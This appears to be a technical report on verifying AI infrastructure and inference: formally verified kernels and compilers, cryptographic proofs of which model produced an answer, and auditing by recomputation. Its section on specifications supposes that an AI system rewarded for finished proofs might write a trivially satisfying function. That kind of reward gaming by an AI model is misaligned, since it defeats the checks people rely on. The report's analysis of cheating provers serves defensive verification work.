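The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls memory and what each program can access. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) proved in Isabelle that its 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 for seL4 itself and the rest for reusable tools. It assumed that the compiler, start-up code and hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors.

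DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested seL4 in its HACMS project. Engineers ran an unmanned helicopter's software on the kernel and gave a team of attackers full control of the compartment that handled the camera. The attackers could crash that compartment but couldn't reach the flight controls. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, and Byron Cook of Amazon discuss wider uses of such methods in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*.

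Cryptographic libraries are well suited to formal verification because their specifications are short mathematical definitions that rarely change. Fiat Cryptography, a tool from MIT, generates elliptic-curve arithmetic code together with a proof of its correctness, and Chrome uses this code. Firefox and the Linux kernel include verified routines from another project, HACL*.

Amazon's cloud service runs a much larger version of the access check above, deciding whether to allow about a billion requests a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov et al., 2024) describes how Amazon spent four years writing a new engine in Dafny and proving that it behaves as intended. The new engine ran three times as fast as the old one, partly because engineers could optimise the code without fear of changing its decisions. In late 2025 Amazon announced a verified component, the Nitro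 Isolation Engine, that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on its Graviton5 processors.

Chip makers also routinely prove arithmetic circuits correct, and have done so since a 1994 division bug in Intel's Pentium led the company to set aside $475 million for replacements.

### From firmware to inference engine

An AI server has many more layers than these examples cover. The lowest is firmware, the software stored with a chip that starts it and loads everything else. *Model Checking Boot Code from AWS Data Centers* (2018) proved that the first code to run on Amazon's servers never reads or writes outside its own memory. That is less than full correctness, but it removes a common way to break in. Most accelerator firmware is closed, so outsiders can't repeat this work on it. (Measured boot can record which firmware started, but the record contains no proof that the firmware is free of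 bugs.)

A hypervisor runs above the firmware and divides one server into several virtual machines. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021), Li and colleagues moved the security-critical parts of Linux's hypervisor into a core of about 3,800 lines of code. They proved that this core protects the virtual machines' data even if an attacker takes over the rest of the hypervisor. This is a good strategy for AI servers, since nobody is likely to verify the millions of lines in Linux.

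Drivers pass work from the operating system to the accelerator. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier checks that Windows drivers follow rules such as releasing every lock they take, but these rules don't cover whether a graphics driver gives each customer's job the right memory. NVIDIA published the source of its Linux driver modules in 2022, but much of the work happens in closed firmware on the chip. There appears to be no published correctness proof for any data-centre GPU driver.

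There is unusually good evidence that formal proof reduces compiler bugs. CompCert, a C compiler, has been proved to preserve a program's meaning when translating it into machine code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) tested CompCert and other compilers on random programs. Every other compiler produced wrong code, but six processor-years of testing found no such error in the then-current version of CompCert.

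Compilers for AI models are at a much earlier stage. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, a personal project, proves that the formulas used to train several kinds of network layer compute exact derivatives. It then generates the GPU code automatically. The code is therefore more likely to match the formulas than if a person had written it separately, but the project does not present this as proof that they match.

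A model's arithmetic runs in GPU kernels, small programs that thousands of threads execute in parallel, for example to multiply two matrices. (They are unrelated to operating-system kernels.) TensorLean, from Columbia University and the security company CertiK, verifies these kernels in PTX, the low-level language into which NVIDIA's compilers translate GPU programs. *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026) reports that TensorLean proved 83 of 149 kernel instances correct and exposed 38 bugs. The bugs may be the better argument for the method, because a model running on a slightly wrong kernel can still produce fluent text, so the error can go unnoticed. A closed NVIDIA program then translates PTX into the chip's instructions, so anyone who relies on a proof about PTX has to trust that step.

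The inference engine sits on top, grouping requests into batches, storing intermediate results and picking tokens. No production engine appears to have a published proof. A usable specification is hard to write because batching causes rounding differences, which in many real engines let one customer's prompt affect another customer's answer. The specification would have to permit those differences while still forbidding the engine to leak text between customers.

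### What stops a proof of the whole stack

Rounding causes problems well beyond batching. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2048 + 1 gives 2048, because the format can't represent 2049. The order of addition therefore changes the result: (2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, but 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050. Real kernels don't satisfy a specification that requires the exact sum, and fixing the order of every addition would rule out the reordering that makes them fast.

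The usual compromise is to bound the error. For a sum of *n* numbers, the worst-case error is roughly (*n* − 1)*u* times the sum of their absolute values, where *u* is the largest relative error of one addition. With 10,000 numbers and 16-bit additions, *u* = 2⁻¹¹ and the bound is nearly five times that sum, which is too loose to be useful. Kernels often add in 32 bits instead, where *u* = 2⁻²⁴ and the bound is about 0.06% of that sum. This is a good bound for one sum, but a model chains many sums through its layers. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has a project on this problem called *AI for Formal Methods*.

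The software also changes constantly, so engineers would have to repair the proofs after every release. The initial proofs for a serving stack of a million lines would take over 1,200 person-years at the rate of the seL4 proof, which was about 790 lines per person-year, excluding the work of building reusable tools. A forum reply in *Is anyone working on formally verified AI toolchains* argues that formal verification suits small programs on simple hardware with long development times, and that AI systems meet none of these conditions.

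One option is to build a simpler system and stop changing it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centres that run fixed software, include only the features they need, and use formal methods for the most critical components. RAND considers them possible today with proven technologies. But they would have limited connectivity and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. To adopt this design, a company that updates its inference engine every few weeks would have to stop those updates and accept the limits on connectivity and access.

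Closed components are as much a commercial problem as a technical one. A chip maker can verify its own firmware, but customers cannot check that verification unless the company publishes the code and the proof. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a talk in which Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots, a research company, set out ways to develop open-source hardware that outsiders could inspect more easily.

### AI systems that write proofs

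Most of the cost of verification has been expert labour, much of which AI systems may replace. They suit this work because the proof checker rejects a faulty proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. At the same workshop, Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed how cheaper verification could help eliminate vulnerabilities in software and hardware.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested language models on writing programs with proofs from 12,504 formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differ between languages, and Dafny's solver also fills in many proof steps that a Lean user has to write out. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

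Those are mostly short programs. *VeruSAGE* (2025) used 849 proof tasks from eight real systems written in Rust, and the best combination of model and tools completed over 80% of them. People had already written the code and the specifications, so the result doesn't show that an AI system could verify a new operating system by itself. All these figures come from 2025 models, and current models can probably do better.

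The volume of proof required is becoming less of an obstacle. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that AI agents at Axiom turned a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of checked Lean. Software is harder than mathematics in this respect, because what must be proved can change when a supplier ships a new chip.

Galois' *High Voltage*, a project that RAND conceived and funded, is a harder test. Galois, a verification company, and Math, Inc. will use AI to try to produce a machine-checked proof that about 1,200 lines of code already deployed in Linux follow their protocol and use memory safely. The code sets up connections for WireGuard, a private-network program. At seL4's rate, verifying it would take one person about a year and a half.

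To help operators of critical infrastructure learn from such work quickly, RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) also proposes technical meetings, in cycles of four to six weeks, to review what AI can do in code analysis and write practical guidance.

### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

When proofs are easy to produce, the specification becomes the weakest point. Suppose someone had specified the access check as "if *allow* returns true, a valid grant exists". A function that always returns false satisfies this, and an AI system rewarded for finished proofs might well write it. Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *VERINA* that the best model they tested wrote a sound and complete specification for only 52.3% of tasks. Newer models should do better, but no proof checker can determine whether a specification matches what people wanted.

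Researchers had proved security properties of the handshake that protects Wi-Fi connections. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker could still decrypt traffic by making a device install the same key twice. The proof was correct, but its model of the protocol didn't include when a device installs the key.

Other failures occur where verified code meets unverified code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems. Most were at this boundary, where the proofs relied on false assumptions about the unverified code. Some of these bugs could crash servers or make them return wrong results.

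The same gap can exist between a verified design and the program that implements it. Anthropic's team checked the main properties of the protocol for FlashProve, its prototype for proving which model produced an answer, in Lean. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

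Engineers usually export a neural network from PyTorch, the standard programming library, into another format before verifying it, and nothing proves that the two versions agree. *TorchLean* (2026) tries to close this gap by defining the network once, in Lean, and using that definition both to run it and to verify it. It also explicitly models 32-bit rounding. Its test cases are classifiers, scientific models and a controller, all far smaller than frontier models.

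Where a full proof would take too much work, engineers can instead test whether the code matches a verified model. Amazon does this for Cedar, its open-source language for access rules. It proves properties of a model written in Lean, then runs the model and the production code on millions of random inputs and compares the answers. Agreement is strong evidence that the two match, but the tests can still miss a rare case.

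### Ratings

| Use | Adversary | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified cryptographic routines in browsers and operating systems | Someone who sends malicious inputs | Production-ready | In wide service, with public code and proofs |
| Cloud authorisation and isolation | A customer trying to reach another's data | Partial | In service, but outsiders can't confirm that the verified version is running |
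| A small verified kernel or hypervisor under an AI server | An intruder who controls one compartment | Partial | Proved at realistic size, but not yet shown in a frontier AI service |
| GPU compilers and kernels | Someone who exploits a bug with chosen inputs | Research | Proofs cover selected kernels and rely on closed software below them |
| A complete inference stack | An outside attacker or a malicious insider | Research | No proof covers the drivers, the engine and the links between layers |

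## Cryptographic proof that a given model produced an output

A verified inference engine only helps customers if the provider runs it, and customers can't see the server to check. A cryptographic proof of inference lets them check that an answer came from a given model without inspecting the server. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, then sends a file with the answer showing that those weights turn the prompt into that text. If the file passes the check, it doesn't matter which program or chip ran the model, or whether the provider is honest.

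This would close the gap left by Replicate's hashes. Evaluators could ask for a proof with every answer in a safety test and record which commitment the proofs refer to. Customers could then check that the proofs for their own answers refer to the same commitment.

### From weights to integers

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a prover from the company MoonMath.ai whose parts are typical of recent systems.

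The provider commits to the weights once per model by encoding them with an error-correcting code and building a Merkle tree over the result. Sable's code doubles the length of the weights, and the encodings of any two different sets of weights differ in about half of their positions or more. If a prover later uses other weights, spot checks at random positions are therefore very likely to find a mismatch with the commitment.

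The network also has to become integer arithmetic, because these proofs work with whole numbers modulo a prime. A weight of 0.37 multiplied by 128 and rounded becomes 47. Results grow as the model multiplies them, so it has to scale them down and round again. The proof expresses each rounding as an equation with a remainder. Dividing 1,000 by 64 and rounding to the nearest integer means finding *c* and *u* such that

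1,000 + 32 = 64*c* + *u*, with 0 ≤ *u* < 64.

The only solution is *c* = 16 and *u* = 8. A prover who claimed *c* = 15 would need *u* = 72, which is out of range.

The modulus also creates a loophole. Modulo 101, 105 is equivalent to 4, so a prover could falsely claim that 15 × 7 is 4 and pass the check. Sable uses a prime modulus of about 2.1 billion, and Solberg proves for each step that the numbers stay too small to wrap around it.

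### A sumcheck by hand

Most of the computation in a transformer is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up.

Let *f*(*a*, *b*) = 1 + 2*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are bits and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The prover claims that the four values of *f* add up to 10.

1. The prover sends the line 3 + 4*X*, which should equal *f*(*X*, 0) + *f*(*X*, 1). The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and checks that 3 + 7 = 10.
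2. The verifier picks a random challenge between 0 and 100, say 5. The line gives 3 + 20 = 23, so the prover now has to show that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) = 23.
3. The prover sends 11 + *X*, which should equal *f*(5, *X*). The verifier checks that 11 + 12 = 23.
4. The verifier picks another challenge, say 2. The line gives 13. The verifier computes *f*(5, 2) = 1 + 10 + 2 = 13 itself and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 11. It can't send 3 + 4*X*, because 3 + 7 isn't 11, so it has to send another line, such as 3 + 5*X*. Two different lines agree at no more than one value, which here is 0. With the challenge 5, the false line gives 28 instead of 23, so the prover has to send a second false line, such as 11 + 6*X*, since 11 + 17 = 28. With the challenge 2, that line gives 23, but *f*(5, 2) is 13, so the verifier rejects.

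A cheating prover goes undetected only if one of the two challenges is the value where a false line meets the true one. The chance of that is at most 2/101, or about 2%. Sable draws its challenges from about 2¹²⁴ possible values, so the chance is negligible.

A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes *n* rounds, so a sum of 8,192 terms takes only 13. For a matrix product *C* = *AB*, the verifier picks random points *r* and *s* and checks one equation that mixes all the entries:

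*C̃*(*r*, *s*) = Σₖ *Ã*(*r*, *k*) · *B̃*(*k*, *s*).

The tilde marks a polynomial that equals the matrix entry when its inputs are bits and is also defined at other inputs, as *f* is at (5, 2). The messages are now quadratics instead of lines, but the argument is the same. At the end the verifier needs one value of *Ã* and one of *B̃*. If *B* holds weights, the prover opens the commitment at that point. *A* holds the output of the previous layer, so its value becomes the next claim to prove. The proof starts at the model's answer and works backwards in this way until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier already knows.

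### Lookups, sampling and the final check

Functions such as the exponential in attention are awkward to write as sums and products. The two sides instead fix a table that lists every valid input with its output, and the prover shows that each pair it used appears there. Sable does this with an equation between fractions, modulo the prime:

Σᵢ 1/(*Z* − *a*ᵢ) = Σᵥ *m*ᵥ/(*Z* − *v*).

Here the *a*ᵢ are the values the computation looked up, the *v* are the table entries, *m*ᵥ is the number of times *v* was looked up, and *Z* is random. The prover first combines each input and its output into one number. If the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the computation looked up 1, 1 and 3, both sides equal 2/(*Z* − 1) + 1/(*Z* − 3). If the prover includes a 7, which is not in the table, the left side gains 1/(*Z* − 7) and no term on the right can cancel it.

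But modulo 101, a prover could add 101 sevens undetected, because 101 copies of the same fraction add up to zero. The number of lookups must therefore stay below the prime. One sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, needs about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, over 300 times Sable's prime, so Sable splits them into groups of at most 2³⁰.

The proof must also cover how each token was chosen. For greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest score, the prover shows that no other token scored higher. Most services instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a random seed gives 0.72. When the probabilities are laid end to end, the second token covers the range from 0.6 to 0.9, which contains 0.72, so only that token passes. Sable derives the seed from a number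 the client supplies, so the provider can't keep redrawing to get a token it prefers.

The prover computes each challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far, so no verifier needs to be online to send challenges, and the prover can't choose a message after seeing the challenge. It can still start over many times hoping for a favorable hash, so the error has to be tiny. Solberg puts Sable's error at 2⁻¹⁰³. To check the finished file, the verifier recomputes the hashes, repeats the checks of every round and compares the openings with the published commitment.

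A proof built this way still reveals some values computed from the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by masking the values with random numbers.

### Why proving is slow

Generating a proof takes far more computation than running the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives arithmetic as the first reason. AI chips get their speed from multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers of 31 to 256 bits. Until very recently, GPU provers didn't use the chips' fast matrix units.

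The prover also handles much more data than an inference engine, which discards most intermediate values. The prover has to account for, encode and hash all of them. For the 16,384-token sequence, Sable commits to about 6 × 10¹¹ numbers. At four bytes each, they take 2.4 terabytes, roughly 75 times the size of the model's 8-bit weights. Sable therefore works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes values instead of storing them.

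Xia and colleagues measured six provers and seven basic operations and found that which operation takes the most time depends on the proof system and the length of the input. A chip that speeds up only one operation is therefore soon limited by another. Lack of memory can also prevent a job from running. One setup for fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model didn't fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU but finished on an 80-gigabyte one. Special-purpose hardware may help eventually, but only three of the twenty accelerator designs they review come with results on machine-learning models, all of them convolutional networks.

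In the fine-tuning tests, the overhead of opening the commitments to fixed weights was nearly the same for 64 tokens as for 2,048. A prover can therefore spread this overhead over a long input or a batch of requests.

### From 13 billion to 400 billion parameters

In 2024, zkLLM proved one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. Xia and colleagues list zkLLM's time as 803 seconds for a 2,048-token prompt, or 0.39 seconds per token, on one A100 GPU.

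DeepProve went back to much smaller models but proved whole generated replies. On ordinary server processors, it proved up to 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3 270M.

Sable (November 2026) proves whole replies from a larger model. On one RTX PRO 6000 GPU, it proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, which is 41 to 50 times as long as its own engine takes to compute them. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter per token, though part of that difference comes from Sable's newer chip.

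FlashProve, the prototype that Anthropic released the same month with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, proves answers from by far the largest model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. This open mixture-of-experts model has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token, so the proof of one token is closer in size to a proof for a 16-billion-parameter model. Solberg finds that FlashProve is about as fast, per active parameter and token, as Sable's proofs of dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

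FlashProve's speed of about 111 tokens a second on one H100 GPU counts every token in a 1,024-token window, most of which may be prompt. By default, the proof checks only the token that follows the window. The prover handles 24 windows at a time, so a batch takes about 221 seconds and yields 24 checked tokens, or about one every nine seconds. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) quotes 58.8 seconds for a single next token, presumably without the savings from batching.

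Besides its default mode, FlashProve has an optional mode that checks every token of a stored reply, though against a looser standard than greedy choice. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers measured no difference in speed.

Even the slow figure is a large improvement on an earlier system, VerInf. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) relays Anthropic's comparison, in which VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. FlashProve processes 1,000 window tokens in nine seconds.

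The company Attestable claims to prove 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. That would be similar to the speeds of Sable and FlashProve per parameter, so it isn't implausible. But the figure comes from the company's own blog post, which nobody has peer-reviewed, and Infobae reports that the company hasn't published its code. Until it does, the figure is weak evidence of how much compute such proofs take.

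The systems also prove different things. Dashes mark details that Xia and colleagues' comparison of systems doesn't give.

| System | Hides the weights | Tokens covered | Random sampling | Proof size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Yes | 2,048, one pass | No | Under 200 kB | One A100 |
| DeepProve | Yes, as described | Whole replies | – | – | CPU servers |
| Attestable (vendor's claim) | Yes, as described | – | – | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | One H100 |
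| FlashProve | Yes, but not the architecture | Up to 1,024 | No | 18.8 MB | One H100 and at least 260 GB of host memory |
| Sable | No | Up to 16,384 | Yes | 106 to 477 MiB | One RTX PRO 6000 |

Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one. A FlashProve proof takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, and a Sable proof takes 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core. Sable also proves that a reply ended where the model's rules require. FlashProve does not, so a reply that the provider cuts short still passes as a shorter reply.

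### The proved model is not quite the served model

All these proofs apply to an exact integer function, but providers serve models in floating point, where rounding varies with the batch. If a provider generates a reply in floating point and then tries to prove it with the integer model, the integer model will often produce a different token somewhere in the reply, and then even an honest provider has no valid proof to offer.

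In FlashProve's tests, its integer model picks a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If these disagreements were independent, even at the lower rate a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand tries. Consistent with this, Ticong reports that none of 192 stored floating-point replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position. FlashProve's looser mode is meant to accept such replies so that honest providers can pass, but its tolerance also gives a dishonest provider some room to cheat.

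A missing proof can leak information. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project despite its name, points out that whether a proof exists depends on hidden values inside the model. Someone who sends enough prompts could learn about those values by seeing which ones get no proof.

Sable avoids the mismatch by making the provider serve the integer model itself. In scans of 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, Solberg found no input that would have stopped an honest prover. However, serving the integer model reduces accuracy. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the 16-bit model's top token at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher, compared with 0.7% higher for a common 8-bit floating-point format.

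A different token isn't necessarily worse, since the top two are often nearly tied. Task results are more informative, and the loss on them looks tolerable for many uses. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models score at most 1.6 points lower on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and at most 1.7 points lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Solberg traces about a third of the perplexity gap for Qwen2.5-32B to the 8-bit numbers used in attention. Using wider numbers would increase the proving time by an estimated 30 to 68%.

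Accuracy scores don't capture every change, though. The integer version of Qwen3-32B opened 527 of its 1,319 mathematics answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the 16-bit version. If rounding can change a model's style this much, a safety test of the 16-bit model may not apply to the integer version, so evaluators would have to test that version directly.

Song's alternative leaves the floating-point engine unchanged and checks random parts of its computation to within rounding error. However, its default settings let a provider get just under half of the computation wrong.

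### The price of use

At Sable's ratio, proving every answer would take 41 to 50 times as much compute as the inference itself. Proving a random 1% of answers would add about 41 to 50% to the total inference compute, and proving one in a thousand would add 4 to 5%. FlashProve's ratio is higher. Its proofs take roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time that vLLM, a widely used inference engine, needs to process the same prompts.

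Random checks can quickly catch a provider that regularly swaps models. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, 44 random checks will expose it with 99% probability. This only works if the provider has to commit to all its answers before it learns which ones it must prove, and if a missing proof counts as a failure.

The 41 to 50% figure is optimistic for a commercial provider because it compares the proof with Sable's own engine, which is slower than standard software. In Solberg's tests, a standard engine running the same model in 8-bit floating point took 0.46 seconds to read a 4,096-token prompt and return the first token. The proof takes about 200 times as long, so proving 1% of requests would triple the compute for work that consists mostly of reading prompts. The ratio is lower for long replies because generating text is slower per token than reading it.

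The provider also has to use the integer model for every answer, because it doesn't know in advance which ones it will have to prove. With 32 requests at a time, Sable's engine generated 213 tokens a second overall, compared with 366 for the standard engine. Serving the same traffic would therefore take about 70% more GPUs, not counting any used to generate proofs.

Solberg prices a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Proving 1% of a billion such requests a day would cost $640,000 a day and occupy about 10,700 GPUs. A regulator could audit a few thousand answers for a few hundred dollars, so occasional audits look much more practical than proofs for every customer.

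### When the weights are public

Verifying an open model's output takes less computation because the weights don't need to be hidden from the customer. In Maverick, a system by Merbaum and colleagues (unrelated to Meta's model of the same name), the server does the large multiplications and sends back the results. The customer's computer checks these results and does the remaining steps itself.

The computer could check a claimed product *y* = *Mx* by picking a random vector *r* and testing whether *r*·*y* = (*r*ᵀ*M*)·*x*. A wrong *y* almost certainly fails. But computing *r*ᵀ*M* from scratch takes as much work as the original product. Merbaum and colleagues therefore encode *M* in advance with an error-correcting code. The code spreads any error across many positions, so the computer only has to combine a few rows of the encoded matrix.

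The server does almost no extra work. With Llama 4, a laptop without a separate graphics chip received 7 to 15 verified tokens a second, and a desktop with a consumer GPU received 24 to 33. Neither could run the model alone. The method also loses little accuracy, with perplexity changing by 0.2% for Llama 4, because the computer returns to floating point between multiplications. However, the tests used a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, and the method doesn't work if the provider keeps its weights secret.

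### Out of reach at large scale?

Several published judgements of these proofs are now out of date. *TopLoc* (2025), which proposes a statistical check, estimated that a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to prove and another 18 to validate. The proving time works out to about 1,000 seconds per token, roughly the time needed to make a separate zkLLM-style proof for each one. But a transformer that reads a finished reply in one pass computes the scores at every position, so a single proof can cover the whole reply. Sable proves twice as many tokens as in *TopLoc*'s example in a minute and a half, and its verifier takes 19 seconds.

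*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) presented an alternative about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method on Llama-2-7B. Solberg measures a gain of at least 40-fold over zkLLM, which suggests that much of the alternative's advantage has gone, although the two comparisons use different models and hardware.

Ansari's September rating, "requires R&D", fits the evidence better. No published system yet combines hidden weights, long contexts and random sampling at 400 billion parameters. FlashProve handles that size on a single GPU, so size alone is no longer the obstacle, but it doesn't support long contexts or sampling. Sable doesn't hide the weights.

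Long contexts may be the hardest part. Sable takes 253 seconds to prove four sequences of 4,096 tokens but 398 seconds to prove one sequence of 16,384, although the total number of tokens is the same. The difference comes from attention, whose computation grows with the square of the sequence length. If the pattern continued, a sequence of 131,072 tokens would take about four hours, but Sable would run out of memory first, because the 16,384-token proof already uses 72 of the GPU's 96 gigabytes. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of layers, which weakens the guarantee.

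Hiding the weights also creates practical problems. FlashProve's commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one. At a billion requests a day, each commitment would last 23 minutes, or about a day and a half if the provider proved only 1% of requests. Customers would also need evidence that each new commitment contains the same weights as the last. Infobae reports that the time it takes to generate a proof might also reveal something about the weights, a weakness that Anthropic acknowledges but left out of this version.

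Commercial chatbots also add text that customers never see, such as standing instructions, search results and hidden reasoning. A verifier needs the complete input to check this kind of proof, so the provider would have to disclose that text or prove facts about it while keeping it secret. Song attempts the second, but the larger systems don't. At 18.8 megabytes per request, a billion proofs a day would total about 19 petabytes, while most of the answers are a few kilobytes long.

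### Anthropic's commitment

Anthropic's public commitment to "provable inference" has so far led to two results, one of which is FlashProve. According to Ticong, FlashProve's repository describes it as an unmaintained research artefact. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy it.

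The other runs on Anthropic's own servers. In an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 19 October 2026, Anthropic announced a prototype that works on production inference and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which has already caught one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic now calls the goal "inference verification" because it wants high confidence that nobody has tampered with the token stream and thinks there are several ways to achieve that.

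The change of name is reasonable for a company defending itself against intruders, since it can trust its own signing keys. But the difference matters a lot to customers, because a signature alone doesn't show that the given weights produced the tokens. Anthropic's update doesn't describe how the prototype shows this, and outsiders have only the company's word that it works.

### Ratings

Cryptographic proof is rated "partial" for auditing selected answers from an open-weight model to catch a host that substitutes a cheaper one. Sable can detect the substitution for models and context lengths that companies serve in practice, and anyone can run its public verifier. However, the host must agree to serve the integer version of the model.

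Cryptographic proof is rated "research" for everyday answers from a closed frontier model. FlashProve is a prototype limited to 1,024 tokens and greedy decoding, and it doesn't prove the floating-point model that customers use. The adversary could be the provider or a government with the chips in its own building. If the proof system is sound, neither could forge a proof without breaking the underlying cryptography or finding a bug in the verifier, but either could run other models without offering proofs for them.

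## Checking outputs by running the computation again

Anyone who has a model's weights can check an answer without a cryptographic proof, by running the model again on the same input. This works on the floating-point model that customers actually use. A typical scheme has five steps:

1. For every request, the provider logs the full input, the output, the model version, the sampling settings and the random seed.
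2. Every hour, say, it builds a Merkle tree over the new entries and publishes the root. From then on it can't change an entry unnoticed.
3. An auditor picks some of the entries at random.
4. A machine that the auditor trusts runs the committed weights on the logged inputs.
5. The auditor compares the results with the logged outputs.

As with random checks of proofs, the auditor must choose only after the provider has published the root.

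Checking an answer takes less compute than writing it, because the checker can score the finished answer in a single pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) reports that checking has three to five times the throughput of generation. Rerunning 1% of answers would therefore add less than 1% to inference compute, while proving 1% of them with Sable would add 41 to 50%.

Such checks can also catch honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test of companies hosting the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions matched a reference version's use of external tools only 61 to 72% of the time. They also cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the service from picking the most likely tokens, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

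### Why the same input can give different outputs

Step 5 is harder because a model doesn't always give the same output for the same input. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different replies, even though the model always picked the highest-scoring token.

The cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. Several things can change that order:

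- Batch size. GPU kernels split long sums differently depending on how many requests they are processing. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab found this to be the main cause.
- Chips and software. Each type of GPU and each version of a kernel has its own way of splitting sums. Spreading a model over several chips splits them again.
- Reading and writing. Engines use different routines to read a finished text and to generate one token by token, so the checker's single pass introduces small differences of its own.

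In mixture-of-experts models, other customers' requests can change which experts process a given token, because each expert may have room for only a limited number of tokens. A token sent to different experts passes through different weights, which can change the result by much more than rounding does.

A small difference in the scores can change the chosen token only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. But once one token changes, every later token can change too. The checker avoids this by feeding in the provider's tokens instead of its own, so the two choices it compares at each step follow the same text.

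### Making the arithmetic repeatable

One remedy is batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab used them to get identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, with an overhead of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a widely used inference engine, later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

Other measurements vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) found that matrix multiplication ran 63% slower, and that a single request needing repeatable output cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) measured a slowdown of up to 36.2 times for matrix products with very long sums. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes the overhead of its batch-invariant kernels as minimal. If so, much of the slowdown comes from general-purpose kernels, and a company can avoid that part by writing kernels for its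 own model.

Repeatable output is also possible with the ordinary kernels. LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them in a batch of fixed shape and discards any that differ. It does this extra work only for requests that need repeatable output. *BlockLock* (2026) always generates in batches of 256 slots, which wastes compute when there are few customers. *Vosti* (2026) uses formal verification to show, under stated assumptions, that a request's output does not depend on how the engine batches it or reuses stored results.

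Vosti notes that vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek have added batch-invariant modes to production software. An exact match still requires the checker to have the same type of chip and the same software as the provider. A provider with several generations of chips would need a trusted machine of each kind, and Karvonen and colleagues expect checkers will often have to tolerate small differences instead.

### Setting a tolerance

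The main method, Token-DiFR, relies on the way most engines pick tokens at random. The engine uses the seed to generate a random number for each candidate token, adds it to the token's score and picks the highest total. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2, and the seed gives 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and 0.5, so the checker expects the second token. The gap is the difference between the expected token's total and the returned token's total, so it is 0 if the provider returned the second token, 0.3 for the first and 1.9 for the third.

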